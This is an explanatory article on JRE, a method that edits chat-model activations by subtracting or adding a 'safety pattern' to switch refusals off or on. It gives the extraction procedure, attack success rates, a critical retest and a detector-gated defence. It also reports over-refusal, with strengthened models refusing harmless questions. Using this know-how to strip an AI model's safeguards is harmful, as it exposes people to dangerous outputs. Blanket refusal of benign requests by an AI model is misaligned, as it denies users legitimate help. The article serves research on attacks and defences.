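# JRE: safety patterns in language model activations and their relation to the refusal direction

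## Refusal, activations and the origin of JRE

JRE, short for "Jailbreaking LLMs through Representation Engineering", is a method for turning a chat model's refusals off or on by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Tianlong Li and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai introduced JRE in January 2024 and changed their account of it several times over the following year. The latest account, *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), traces refusal to a "safety pattern", a characteristic pattern of activity that harmful questions trigger in each layer of the model. The researchers claim that 90 pairs of questions at most are enough to find it. Subtracting the pattern makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes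 the model harder to trick. They report that the model's other abilities hardly change.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At that stage the model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. It learns to refuse in later training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely, such as a useful reply to an ordinary question or a polite refusal to help with a crime. Developers may add adversarial training, which trains the model to refuse disguised requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, adversarial training makes models more resistant to misuse, but attackers still bypass it.

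Training adjusts a model's billions of weights, the numbers, fixed after training, that determine how it turns input into output, until it refuses where the developer wants it to. Nobody writes an explicit rule for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or specifies what inside the model should connect that distinction to the words "I cannot help with that". JRE is one attempt to find out how the trained model makes the distinction and connects it to a refusal.

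A jailbreak usually means a prompt that gets past a model's refusal training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines it as a harmful request wrapped in some framing, such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario, designed to bypass that training. The framing changes how the request is presented but not how harmful it is. Attackers can also use automated search to find a near-gibberish string that has the same effect when added after a harmful request. JRE is a jailbreak in a looser sense, because the user asks the harmful question plainly and the tampering happens inside the model.

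### Layers, activations and white-box access

A chat model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adjusts the vectors. The model then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

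An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Each number in it is a coordinate, which the JRE papers call a "feature". The first JRE experiments used two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The smaller one has 7 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, so it computes about 131,000 coordinates for every token. The larger one has 13 billion weights, 40 layers and 5,120 coordinates per activation.

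The last token of the prompt matters most here. Information flows only forwards through the text, so only the activations at this position can reflect the whole question. The model computes the first word of its reply from these activations, so if it is about to refuse, they should already contain some trace of that.

An activation can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting one activation from another gives a direction in that space. The dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$, and is computed by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Most work in this field consists of finding a useful $v$ and then moving $h$ along it.

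Doing so requires white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes white-box attackers, who know a model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only send it queries, in its survey of attacks on machine learning. A customer of a commercial chatbot has black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released, has full white-box access, and the developer cannot supervise what they do with it. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, people have already retrained many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. JRE can achieve a similar result with less effort because it needs no retraining.

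### Representation engineering

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named and described the approach that JRE borrows. Much research on the insides of neural networks works from the bottom up, tracing individual neurons and the circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues proposed working from the top down, starting with a concept such as honesty or harmfulness and looking for it in the activation as a whole. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes two defining steps in this approach. Representation reading runs contrasting inputs through the model and locates the resulting difference in its activations. Representation control uses that difference to change the model's behavior.

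They tested harmfulness on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one, subtracted the activations within each pair, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most, which they took as $v$. On held-out instructions, the score $h \cdot v$ separated harmful from harmless with over 90% accuracy.

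Zou and colleagues then applied the same reading to jailbroken prompts. Telling Vicuna to open its answer with an agreeable phrase got past its refusals about half the time, and adding a gibberish suffix nearly always did. The reading still separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90% accuracy. The jailbreaks apparently did not work by making the model represent harmful requests as safe, so Zou and colleagues concluded that something else must explain why it complied.

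Instructions from AdvBench and messages from ShareGPT differ in style and subject as well as in harmfulness, so part of the accuracy of a direction that separates the two collections may come from those other differences.

For control, Zou and colleagues set out three ways of changing an activation $h$ with a vector $v$:

- Linear combination, $h' = h \pm v$, shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the input.
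- The piece-wise operation, $h' = h + \mathrm{sign}(h \cdot v)\,v$, pushes an activation further towards whichever side it is already on.
- Projection, $h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$, removes whatever part of the activation lies along $v$.

JRE uses linear combination. Refusal-direction ablation, which Arditi and colleagues published later in 2024, uses projection.

Zou and colleagues used their harmfulness vector to protect the model. Unmodified Vicuna refused 99% of plainly worded harmful instructions, but only 65% under the manual jailbreak and 16% under the gibberish suffix. The piece-wise operation raised refusal to 84% under the manual jailbreak and 83% under the suffix. It also increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. With no jailbreak present, the model followed 88% of harmless instructions, down from 94%. With plain addition of the vector, it followed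 86%.

In the same paper, however, Zou and colleagues found that adding a vector for happiness to the activations of the 13B Llama 2 chat model raised its compliance with harmful instructions from 0% to 100%. A vector for sadness left it at 0%. This was evidence, three months before the first JRE paper, that adding a fixed vector could switch off refusal in one of the two models Li and colleagues later tested. Whether refusal had a vector of its own was still an open question.

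Zou and colleagues also ranked the kinds of evidence such work can produce, and their ranking is useful for judging JRE. An accurate reading shows only that a pattern of activity is correlated with a concept. If changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour, the pattern has a causal effect. Removing the pattern and measuring what the model loses tests whether it is necessary. The test for sufficiency is to remove the concept entirely, restore only the pattern and check whether the behaviour returns.

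### The first version: an attack

*Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs* (Li, Zheng and Huang, 2024), the first version of the JRE paper, appeared on 12 January 2024. Its starting point was that prompt-based jailbreaks stop working once developers train against them. Many of the prompts that Gelei Deng and colleagues had published in 2023 no longer worked on ChatGPT after OpenAI's updates. Li, Zheng and Huang had also noticed that a model refuses very different harmful questions in much the same way. They guessed that sensitive words in the question induce a common "defense representation" in the activations at every layer, and that a model without it would answer.

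JRE uses two ideas from Zou and colleagues, contrasting inputs and editing activations, but reverses the edit so that it suppresses refusal. (The JRE paper slightly misdescribes the earlier work. It says Zou and colleagues added suffixes to raise the rate of jailbreaks, but they added them to test whether the harmfulness reading would still hold with them present.) The JRE researchers also built a more closely matched set of inputs, JailEval, by expanding a question set by Deng and colleagues. It covers nine themes, from privacy to national security, and pairs each harmful question with a harmless one that has the same sentence structure. This removes much of the difference in style that clouds the comparison between AdvBench and ShareGPT. JRE computes one vector per layer from these contrastive pairs and subtracts a scaled copy of it as the model generates each new token.

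They tested the method on the two Llama chat models. JailEval has 90 harmful questions by one description in the paper and 180 by another. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 90, and the later paper describes the set as 90 pairs, so 180 is probably the count of harmful and harmless questions together. On that reading the results come to this:

| Model | Harmful questions answered, unmodified | Answered after subtraction | Answered among those first refused |
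|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 22 of 90 (24.44%) | 85 of 90 (94.44%) | 63 of 68 (92.65%) |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 18 of 90 (20.00%) | 68 of 90 (75.56%) | 50 of 72 (69.44%) |

The effect is large and seems unlikely to be due to chance, but it was measured under favourable conditions. Li, Zheng and Huang extracted the vector from JailEval questions that the model had refused and then measured success on JailEval, so the figures are weak evidence of how the vector would do on new questions. The figures are also the best from several settings, compared on those same questions; at the strongest setting, neither model produced valid output. They also do not explain how they decided that a question counted as answered. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered, so a lenient judge can inflate it by passing replies that open agreeably but offer nothing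 useful. The unmodified models already answered a fifth or more of the questions, which suggests that parts of JailEval fall outside what Meta had trained them to refuse.

Two claims in this version go well beyond the experiments. The first is that the method applies to any open-source model, though Li, Zheng and Huang tested only two models from a single family. The second is that fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, does not affect the method. They report no experiment on this and ran the method on the models as Meta had released them. The claim is reasonable in one respect, since someone who holds the weights can extract a new vector from the fine-tuned model, whereas a prompt that has stopped working is no longer useful. But it assumes that the retrained model still refuses in a way that subtraction can undo, and a developer could train the model to prevent that.

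### Later versions: an explanation

A second version followed on 17 February 2024. It introduced the name JRE, replaced "defense representation" with "safety patterns", and extended the tests to seven models. It also added a defence that strengthens the pattern. The abstract and the list of contributions still presented a new attack.

The third version had a new title, *Rethinking Jailbreaking through the Lens of Representation Engineering*, and a new emphasis. By the time Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the paper in the proceedings of COLING 2025, a computational linguistics conference in Abu Dhabi, it was titled *Revisiting Jailbreaking for Large Language Models* and had nine authors instead of three. The abstract no longer mentions JRE by name or includes the claim about fine-tuning. In 2024, the first contribution listed was a jailbreaking method for any open-source model. In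 the later text, it is a potential reason why models can still be jailbroken after safety training, which is that they contain safety patterns. The paper still includes the attack, now tested on eight models and several independent question sets, but uses it as evidence for this explanation.

This claim is more interesting and harder to establish. If subtracting a vector stops a model from refusing, the vector has a causal effect on refusal, which is enough for an attack. An explanation of jailbreaking would also have to show that ordinary jailbreak prompts, where nobody edits the activations directly, succeed because they fail to trigger the safety pattern.

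The Vicuna result complicates this, because the jailbreaks stopped the refusals but left the internal mark of harmfulness in place. Recognising harm and refusing may therefore be separate inside a model. *HARC* (2026), a later paper on defences, derives separate directions for the two. It finds the refusal direction by comparing refusals of harmful prompts with compliant answers to them, and the harmfulness direction by comparing those compliant answers with answers to harmless prompts. Li and colleagues compare harmful questions that the model refused with harmless questions that it answered. Their pairs differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a safety pattern may contain the mark of harmfulness, of refusal, or of both.

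## How a safety pattern is extracted

To extract a safety pattern, Li and colleagues look for differences between paired activations that are consistent across pairs. Apart from running the model, the procedure uses only averages, variances and a sort.

### The question pairs

Li and colleagues' JailEval dataset has ten pairs of questions for each of nine themes: harmful, privacy, adult, unlawful, political, unauthorized practice, government, misleading and national security. The two questions in a pair differ by one or a few words. For example, one pair asks how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Subtracting the activations for the second question from those for the first should cancel most of what the model computes about the shared wording. The remainder reflects the harmfulness of the first question, but also every other difference between bombs and cakes. Averaging over pairs on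 many subjects should shrink those other differences, unless the harmful questions share something besides harmfulness, such as violent or legal vocabulary.

"Harmful" is a loose label here. Li and colleagues' examples for the nine themes include a question about the asker's chance of developing type 2 diabetes (unauthorized practice) and a request to promote the idea that the White House is visible from outer space (misleading). A cautious chat model may decline these requests, but they otherwise have little in common with requests about bomb-making.

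For each model, the researchers keep only the pairs in which the model refuses the harmful question and answers the harmless one, so 90 pairs is the maximum. Yi-chat-6B, which is more permissive than Llama 2, answered 53 of the harmful questions by the second version's keyword count, leaving at most 37 usable pairs. Some themes can also lose more pairs than others, since Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 does not refuse in every theme.

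A filter like this makes sense because a pair in which the model answers both questions contains no refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) also screens prompts by whether the model tends to refuse them. The filter also makes the differences mix harmfulness with refusal.

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal by including harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful prompts closer to refused harmful prompts than to harmless ones. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine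 similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

JRE reads the last token of the whole prompt. In a chat model's usual format that is the later position, so a safety pattern probably reflects refusal more than harm. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* also reports that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This supports the same interpretation, because JRE looks for whatever stays constant across nine themes.

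### From differences to a pattern

Li and colleagues chose the last token because they assumed its activation holds the most information in its layer. Other choices could give a quite different vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. They computed the vectors from the same samples in seven prompt formats. The vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 but worked about equally well, so a vector that changes behaviour is not necessarily the only one that would.

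Suppose that $k$ pairs pass the filter. Let $a_{l,j}(q)$ be coordinate $j$ of the last token's activation at layer $l$ when the model reads question $q$. The difference for pair $i$ is

$$d^{(i)}_{l,j} = a_{l,j}(\text{harmful}_i) - a_{l,j}(\text{harmless}_i)$$

Each coordinate then has a mean difference and a variance, which measures how much the difference changes from pair to pair:

$$m_{l,j} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d^{(i)}_{l,j} \qquad\qquad s^2_{l,j} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(d^{(i)}_{l,j} - m_{l,j}\right)^2$$

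JRE sorts the layer's $H$ coordinates by variance and keeps the $N = \lfloor \alpha H \rfloor$ with the smallest. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction to keep, and the brackets mean rounding down. The safety pattern for layer $l$ is

$$SP_{l,j} = \begin{cases} m_{l,j} & \text{if } j \text{ is among the } N \text{ least variable coordinates of layer } l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

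The selected coordinates can differ from layer to layer. If $\alpha$ were 1, the pattern would be the difference-in-means for the filtered pairs. A second parameter, $\beta$, sets how strongly the researchers subtract or add the pattern after extracting it.

### Does a stable difference mark a safety feature?

The pairs in JailEval cover very different subjects. Li and colleagues argue that all they have in common is the contrast between a harmful question and a harmless one, so the coordinates whose differences vary least across pairs should reflect that contrast. A toy model with four coordinates and three pairs, in which JRE keeps two of the coordinates, is enough to test this argument.

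| Coordinate | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean | Variance | Kept? | Value in pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.027 | yes | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.007 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 14 | no | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.06 | no | 0 |

The pattern is (2.0, 0, 0, 0). Coordinate 1 fits the argument, since its difference is large and hardly changes from pair to pair. Dropping coordinate 3 is also reasonable. Its mean is as large as that of coordinate 1, but its values differ even in sign, and another three pairs could easily give a mean of zero or below.

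The rule handles the other two coordinates badly because it ranks coordinates only by how much their differences vary, not by how large those differences are. Coordinate 2 has nearly the same value for harmful and harmless questions, so its difference is the most stable and it takes one of the two places. Keeping it does no direct damage, since subtracting a value near zero changes almost nothing, but it leaves out coordinate 4, which is lower for the harmful question in every pair, by about 1.

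The same thing can happen in a real model if some coordinates have a much smaller range than others. A coordinate that barely changes across prompts will have a tiny variance and a mean near zero, so the rule will select it early.

Ranking by the size of the mean relative to the spread avoids this. Dividing each mean by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and ignoring the sign gives scores of about 12.2, 0, 0.5 and 4.1. Coordinates 1 and 4 win, and the pattern becomes (2.0, 0, 0, −1.0). Similar rules exist. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes one, SDCV, which divides the difference between two groups' means by the sum of their variances. (It applies the score to features that a separate network has extracted from the activations, not to raw coordinates.)

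There is still a reason to prefer low variance. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector, so the mean difference recovers that vector perfectly. Real pairs add noise, and the mean is most reliable in the coordinates with the least noise. On this reading, JRE keeps the coordinates whose means are estimated most reliably. This sensibly guards against coordinates like the third one, but a mean can be estimated precisely and still be zero.

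Experiments by Braun and colleagues also support part of the original argument. The team tested steering on the smaller Llama 2 chat model with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering worked better on the sets where the paired differences pointed in a consistent direction. It also worked better where the two groups of activations lay far apart relative to their spread, which is closer to the alternative rule than to JRE's. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), again found that agreement in direction correlated with every measure of steering success. However, both studies measured the consistency of whole vectors and did not test selecting single coordinates.

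### How many pairs are enough

Ranking coordinates by variance requires enough pairs to estimate each variance accurately. With a single pair, every variance is zero and the ranking is meaningless. If the differences are normally distributed, the typical error of a variance estimated from $k$ pairs is about $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$ of its true value, or roughly 70% with 5 pairs, 24% with 37 and 15% with 90. Sorting compounds the problem because some of the 4,096 coordinates will look stable only because the few available pairs happened to agree, and these move to the top of the list.

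The means are also uncertain. Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen samples varied widely between draws, while vectors from 200 to 500 samples were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The number of pairs left in JailEval after filtering falls between those ranges. A pattern from a few dozen pairs may well suppress refusal, but its particular coordinates are less certain.

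### The perplexity test

Li and colleagues tested the selection rule by comparing it with two others, one that picks coordinates at random and one that picks those with the highest variance. They judged the model's output by its perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (a different $N$ from the one above), it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

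where $P$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If it gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low and gibberish scores high. The scoring model here was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

In one example from the paper, the output had a perplexity of 22.30 with low-variance selection, 1,822.91 with random selection and 2,103.05 with high-variance selection. Four unmodified chat models in the same paper averaged between about 15 and 36 on harmful prompts, and an example of garbled text scored 320.24. Low-variance selection therefore kept the output in the normal range, while random and high-variance selection apparently garbled it.

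One case is weak evidence, and the gap could also have a simpler explanation. Coordinates with low variance are likely to have small values, so their means tend to be small too. Subtracting them may disturb the model less only because the change is smaller. A fairer test would rescale the three patterns to the same length before subtracting them and include a pattern chosen by mean relative to spread.

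Evidence that the selected coordinates relate to safety has to come from the change in refusals, which Li and colleagues measured separately. A normal perplexity doesn't show this, because the text would also be fluent if nothing were subtracted.

JRE found that subtracting a pattern had little effect on refusal when the pattern included too small a fraction of the coordinates, and made the output repetitive and confused when it included too large a fraction. The paper attributes the confused output to the pattern picking up coordinates that carry the meaning of the question. This fits its account of the rule, but it fits the simpler explanation equally well, since a pattern with more coordinates is also a larger change.

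*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) chooses coordinates by a different rule. It finds a safety direction with principal component analysis, then strengthens refusal by adding only the coordinates of that direction with the largest values. Across several models, this rule beat random selection in the vast majority of cases, and changing a small share of the coordinates worked about as well as changing them all. Choosing coordinates carefully can therefore help, but low variance is not the only useful criterion, and this result gives no reason to think it is the best.

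Perplexity is also a poor guide to quality once a text is roughly fluent. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns that highly repetitive text can have low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. Among the samples examined in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a passage of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence with an unexpected word had the highest. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the scoring model has less context. Refusals are usually shorter than answers, which may be why the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model's average perplexity on harmful prompts fell from 35.79 to 14.93 when Li and colleagues weakened its safety pattern. The drop is therefore little evidence that the model's writing improved.

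Scores from different scoring models are not comparable either. In *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking, ordinary text from Llama 2 had a median perplexity of 4.22 when scored with the much newer Gemma 4 31B. A jump from 22 to about 2,000 under the same scoring model is still meaningful despite all these objections, but a small difference would not be.

### What the t-SNE plots can show

Li and colleagues also plot the last-token activation for each prompt as a dot. Each activation has thousands of coordinates, so they use t-SNE to arrange the dots in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. t-SNE converts the distances between the original activations into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour, then moves the dots until the neighbour probabilities in the plot match the original ones as closely as possible.

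In a t-SNE plot of activations from the first layer of the smaller Llama 2 model, harmful and harmless questions form clearly separate groups. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of question produce systematically different activations. Earlier mathematical work showed that t-SNE preserves clusters that are round and well separated in the original data.

The reverse inference, from separated clusters in the plot to separated activations, is weaker. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data whose clusters barely separate. Adding the same constant to every squared distance between data points leaves the plot unchanged, even when the constant is so large that all the points become almost equally far apart, because each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. The width of the gap between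 harmful and harmless dots therefore does not show how far apart the activations are. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers, so a few prompts that the model represents very differently could be plotted among the rest and go unnoticed.

Even a real gap between the two groups may reflect something other than safety. The harmful questions in the first-layer plot came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from GPT-4, so the groups probably differ in style as well. The same plot includes jailbreak prompts that an automated tool wrote by placing harmful requests inside three kinds of scenario. These prompts form three clusters, one for each scenario, which suggests that first-layer activations largely reflect wording. Shen and colleagues interpret their own plots of a Llama 3.1 model similarly. At layer 4, harmful and harmless prompts were mixed while jailbreak prompts stood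 apart. The harmful and harmless prompts separated only in deeper layers.

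## What happens when the pattern is weakened or strengthened

Once JRE has a safety pattern for each layer, it subtracts the patterns from the model's activations or adds them while the model runs. If $h_l$ is the last token's activation at layer $l$ and $SP_l$ is that layer's pattern, the two edits are

$$\text{weakening: } h'_l = h_l - \beta\,SP_l \qquad\qquad \text{strengthening: } h'_l = h_l + \beta\,SP_l$$

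where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength. The shift at a given layer is the same for every prompt. Li and colleagues normally weaken the pattern at every layer, and the edits can accumulate. Each layer adds its own result to the activation it receives, so a change made at one layer carries over into the next, where JRE makes another.

### Results of weakening

The January 2024 version of the JRE paper extracted its vectors from JailEval and tested them on the same questions. In the COLING version, Li and colleagues still used JailEval for extraction but tested on other sets, including 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4 judged whether the model had answered, and people then reviewed the results. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the mean perplexity of the answers to AdvBench.

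| Model | AdvBench requests answered | MMLU score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.39% → 96.92% | 47.04% → 46.89% | 14.95 → 21.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.15% → 99.42% | 66.02% → 65.76% | 35.79 → 14.93 |
| Yi 34B chat | 4.62% → 94.81% | 73.15% → 73.15% | 14.69 → 27.08 |
| Yi 6B chat | 45.96% → 97.12% | 62.75% → 62.65% | 16.30 → 16.19 |
| Zephyr 7B | 47.69% → 90.96% | 59.38% → 58.85% | 15.57 → 16.20 |

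The smaller Llama 2 model went from answering 2 of the 520 requests to answering 504. A change this large on new questions is strong evidence that subtracting the patterns suppresses refusal. The results for Yi 6B and Zephyr are less informative because both models answered nearly half of the requests before the subtraction. Llama 3 also went from answering 3% to 94% of HarmfulQ, a set of 200 harmful questions.

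Li and colleagues used different settings for different models, and for some models they also changed the settings slightly between question sets. If they chose those settings based on results from the same questions, the percentages somewhat overstate how well the method would do on new ones.

None of the five models lost more than about half a point on MMLU, so the edit apparently leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. But multiple-choice questions need only very short answers, and a model can keep picking the right option while its longer answers become repetitive or confused. The test also reveals little about a weak model such as Falcon 7B, which scored 27.50% before the edit, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

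Perplexity, which covers longer answers, rose by about 42% on Llama 2 7B and 84% on Yi 34B. These increases suggest some damage, but perplexity is too rough a measure to show how much. People had to read the answers to find out whether they were any good.

### A retest by other researchers

In *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared JRE with other attacks. Li and colleagues had not published their code, so Xu and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description, with the original settings. They tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to catch jailbreaks that produce empty answers.

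Three people rated each answer from the smaller Llama 2 model, and the majority decided the final rating. They counted an answer as useful only if someone with the harmful goal could act on it immediately. A "language flaw" meant heavy repetition, a mixture of refusal and help, or vagueness, so a flawed answer could still be readable.

| Measure, Llama 2 7B chat after weakening | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
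|---|---|---|
| No refusal keyword in the answer | 80% | 90% |
| Relevant answer, according to GPT-4 | 76% | 72% |
| Relevant answer, according to people | 66% | 62% |
| Useful answer, according to people | 60% | 42% |
| Language flaws, according to people | 64% | 68% |

JRE still stopped the model from refusing most requests, but the answers were much worse than a success rate of 96.92% would suggest. The larger Llama 2 model gave better answers. GPT-4, the only judge for that model, found flaws in 36% of its answers on AdvBench and 44% on StrongREJECT. Each set had only 50 requests, so each figure is uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way.

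Xu and colleagues explain the poor quality geometrically. If a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in activation space, a vector based on the average difference between the two groups may not point straight across that boundary, because the vector depends on every difference between the groups.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and harmfulness depends only on the first, but the harmful prompts in the sample also happen to be more formal, which raises the second. The mean difference might then be (1, 3). Subtracting enough of it would move a harmful prompt across the boundary, but would also move it three times as far along the second coordinate, which is unrelated to harm. If the low-variance rule kept only the second coordinate, the vector would be (0, 3), and subtracting any amount of it would never move the prompt across the boundary because the two are parallel.

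Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that JRE moved activations across the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an activation came from a harmful prompt. After JRE's edit, the average probability was below 0.1% on both Llama 2 models. Zou and colleagues' older method left it between 7% and 10%, yet GPT-4 judged more of that method's answers relevant. Unwanted movement along the boundary or too large a shift would therefore probably explain JRE's fewer relevant answers better than a failure to make the activations look harmless.

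The retest should be treated with caution for two reasons. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a weak result for JRE made theirs look better. They also extracted the vectors from different data, using 140 harmful instructions from existing collections and 140 harmless ones from GPT-4. They describe the subtraction as random, without the closely matched wording of JailEval's instructions. Vectors from unmatched instructions would reflect more differences in subject and style, which could make the answers worse.

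### What the judges counted

In their experiments, Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to decide whether a text was "essentially answering the question rather than refusing". An answer can meet this standard and still be vague, wrong or off topic. One of nine answers they present as successful jailbreaks responds to a question about filming pornography with tips on filming nature documentaries. Xu and colleagues' criterion for a relevant answer explicitly excludes replies unrelated to the user's goal.

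Li and colleagues did check their automatic judges against people, using 50 answers each from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. After weakening, GPT-4 with manual review counted 49 successes for each model, while the people in the check counted 48 and 49. But the manual evaluations used the same question as GPT-4. The close agreement shows that the judges could recognise a refusal, and reveals little about whether the answers would help anyone. (The human reviewers for the February 2024 version, *Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs*, did mark repetitive and inconsistent answers as failures, so they excluded at least some of the bad output.)

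GPT-4 and people counted 99.42% of the weakened Llama 3 model's answers to AdvBench as successes. Llama Guard, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, marked 88.85% of them as unsafe.

The choice of judge can matter far more than this. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight prompt-based attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests for each model. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A stricter evaluator, which also scored how specific and convincing the answer was, counted 4 of 150 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

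JRE does not translate anything, so its success rate is unlikely to be inflated this much. The stricter evaluator was also a language model, and Nguyen and colleagues had not independently checked its accuracy. Still, their result shows that an attack can avoid almost all refusals and still hardly ever get a useful answer.

A rough calculation suggests that the different ways of judging success account for about half of the gap between the two papers' results for JRE. With keyword matching, JRE's success rate against Llama 2 7B on AdvBench was 100% in Li and colleagues' February 2024 version and 80% in the retest. The two keyword lists are nearly the same, so most of that 20-point difference must come from other differences, such as the extraction data, the rebuilt code or the choice of requests. Within the retest, switching from keywords to human ratings of usefulness lowered the rate by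 another 20 points, to 60%. On StrongREJECT, the same switch lowered it by 48 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 unmodified AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B chat 100 times each, using a common setting that makes the model's answers vary. The stricter evaluator found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. A success rate of 0.39% before the edit therefore does not mean the unmodified model would almost never answer. Weakening the pattern may be making an already possible answer much more likely.

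### Strengthening and over-refusal

If subtracting the patterns suppresses refusal, adding them should induce it. In the February 2024 version of *Open the Pandora's Box of LLMs*, Li and colleagues tested this on 66 jailbreak prompts made with ReNeLLM, a tool that rewrites harmful requests and hides them in a scenario such as a story to complete. Strengthening the patterns reduced the number of prompts that worked from 62 to 0 on the smaller Llama 2 model and from 60 to 0 on the larger one.

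The researchers then asked the strengthened models JailEval's harmless questions. The share they answered fell from 100% to 0%, and they refused even a question about popular tourist destinations in China.

Given this result, the jailbreak test with 66 prompts cannot show that strengthening the pattern helps a model recognise disguised harm, because a model that refuses everything will also refuse every jailbreak. It does show that the pattern has a causal effect in both directions, since adding it produces refusals and subtracting it removes them. A large enough shift would also explain the over-refusal, because later layers will then process a harmless question like one the model should refuse.

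The COLING version reports a less complete defence. Li and colleagues collected 50 working jailbreak prompts from each of three tools and strengthened the pattern in Llama 2 7B chat. Eight prompts (16%) still worked from GCG, which adds near-gibberish suffixes, nine (18%) from ReNeLLM, and five (10%) from PAIR, which uses a second language model to refine its prompts. This version leaves out the test on harmless questions, so the edit's effect on them is unknown. The jailbreaks that still worked might mean that the edit was gentler than before, and a gentler edit might have spared harmless questions.

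### Adding a detector

Li and colleagues proposed strengthening the pattern only when a detector flags the prompt as harmful, so that the model doesn't refuse everything. The detector is a small classifier with two linear layers, and its input is the last token's activation after the model's first layer. When it flags a prompt, the system adds the safety patterns at all the remaining layers.

The training set contained 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless questions written by GPT-4. The test set contained another 80 of each, plus 150 disguised requests from ReNeLLM. The detector classified 99.36% of the 310 test prompts correctly, getting about two wrong. Its training set included no disguised requests, so it may have learned to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form.

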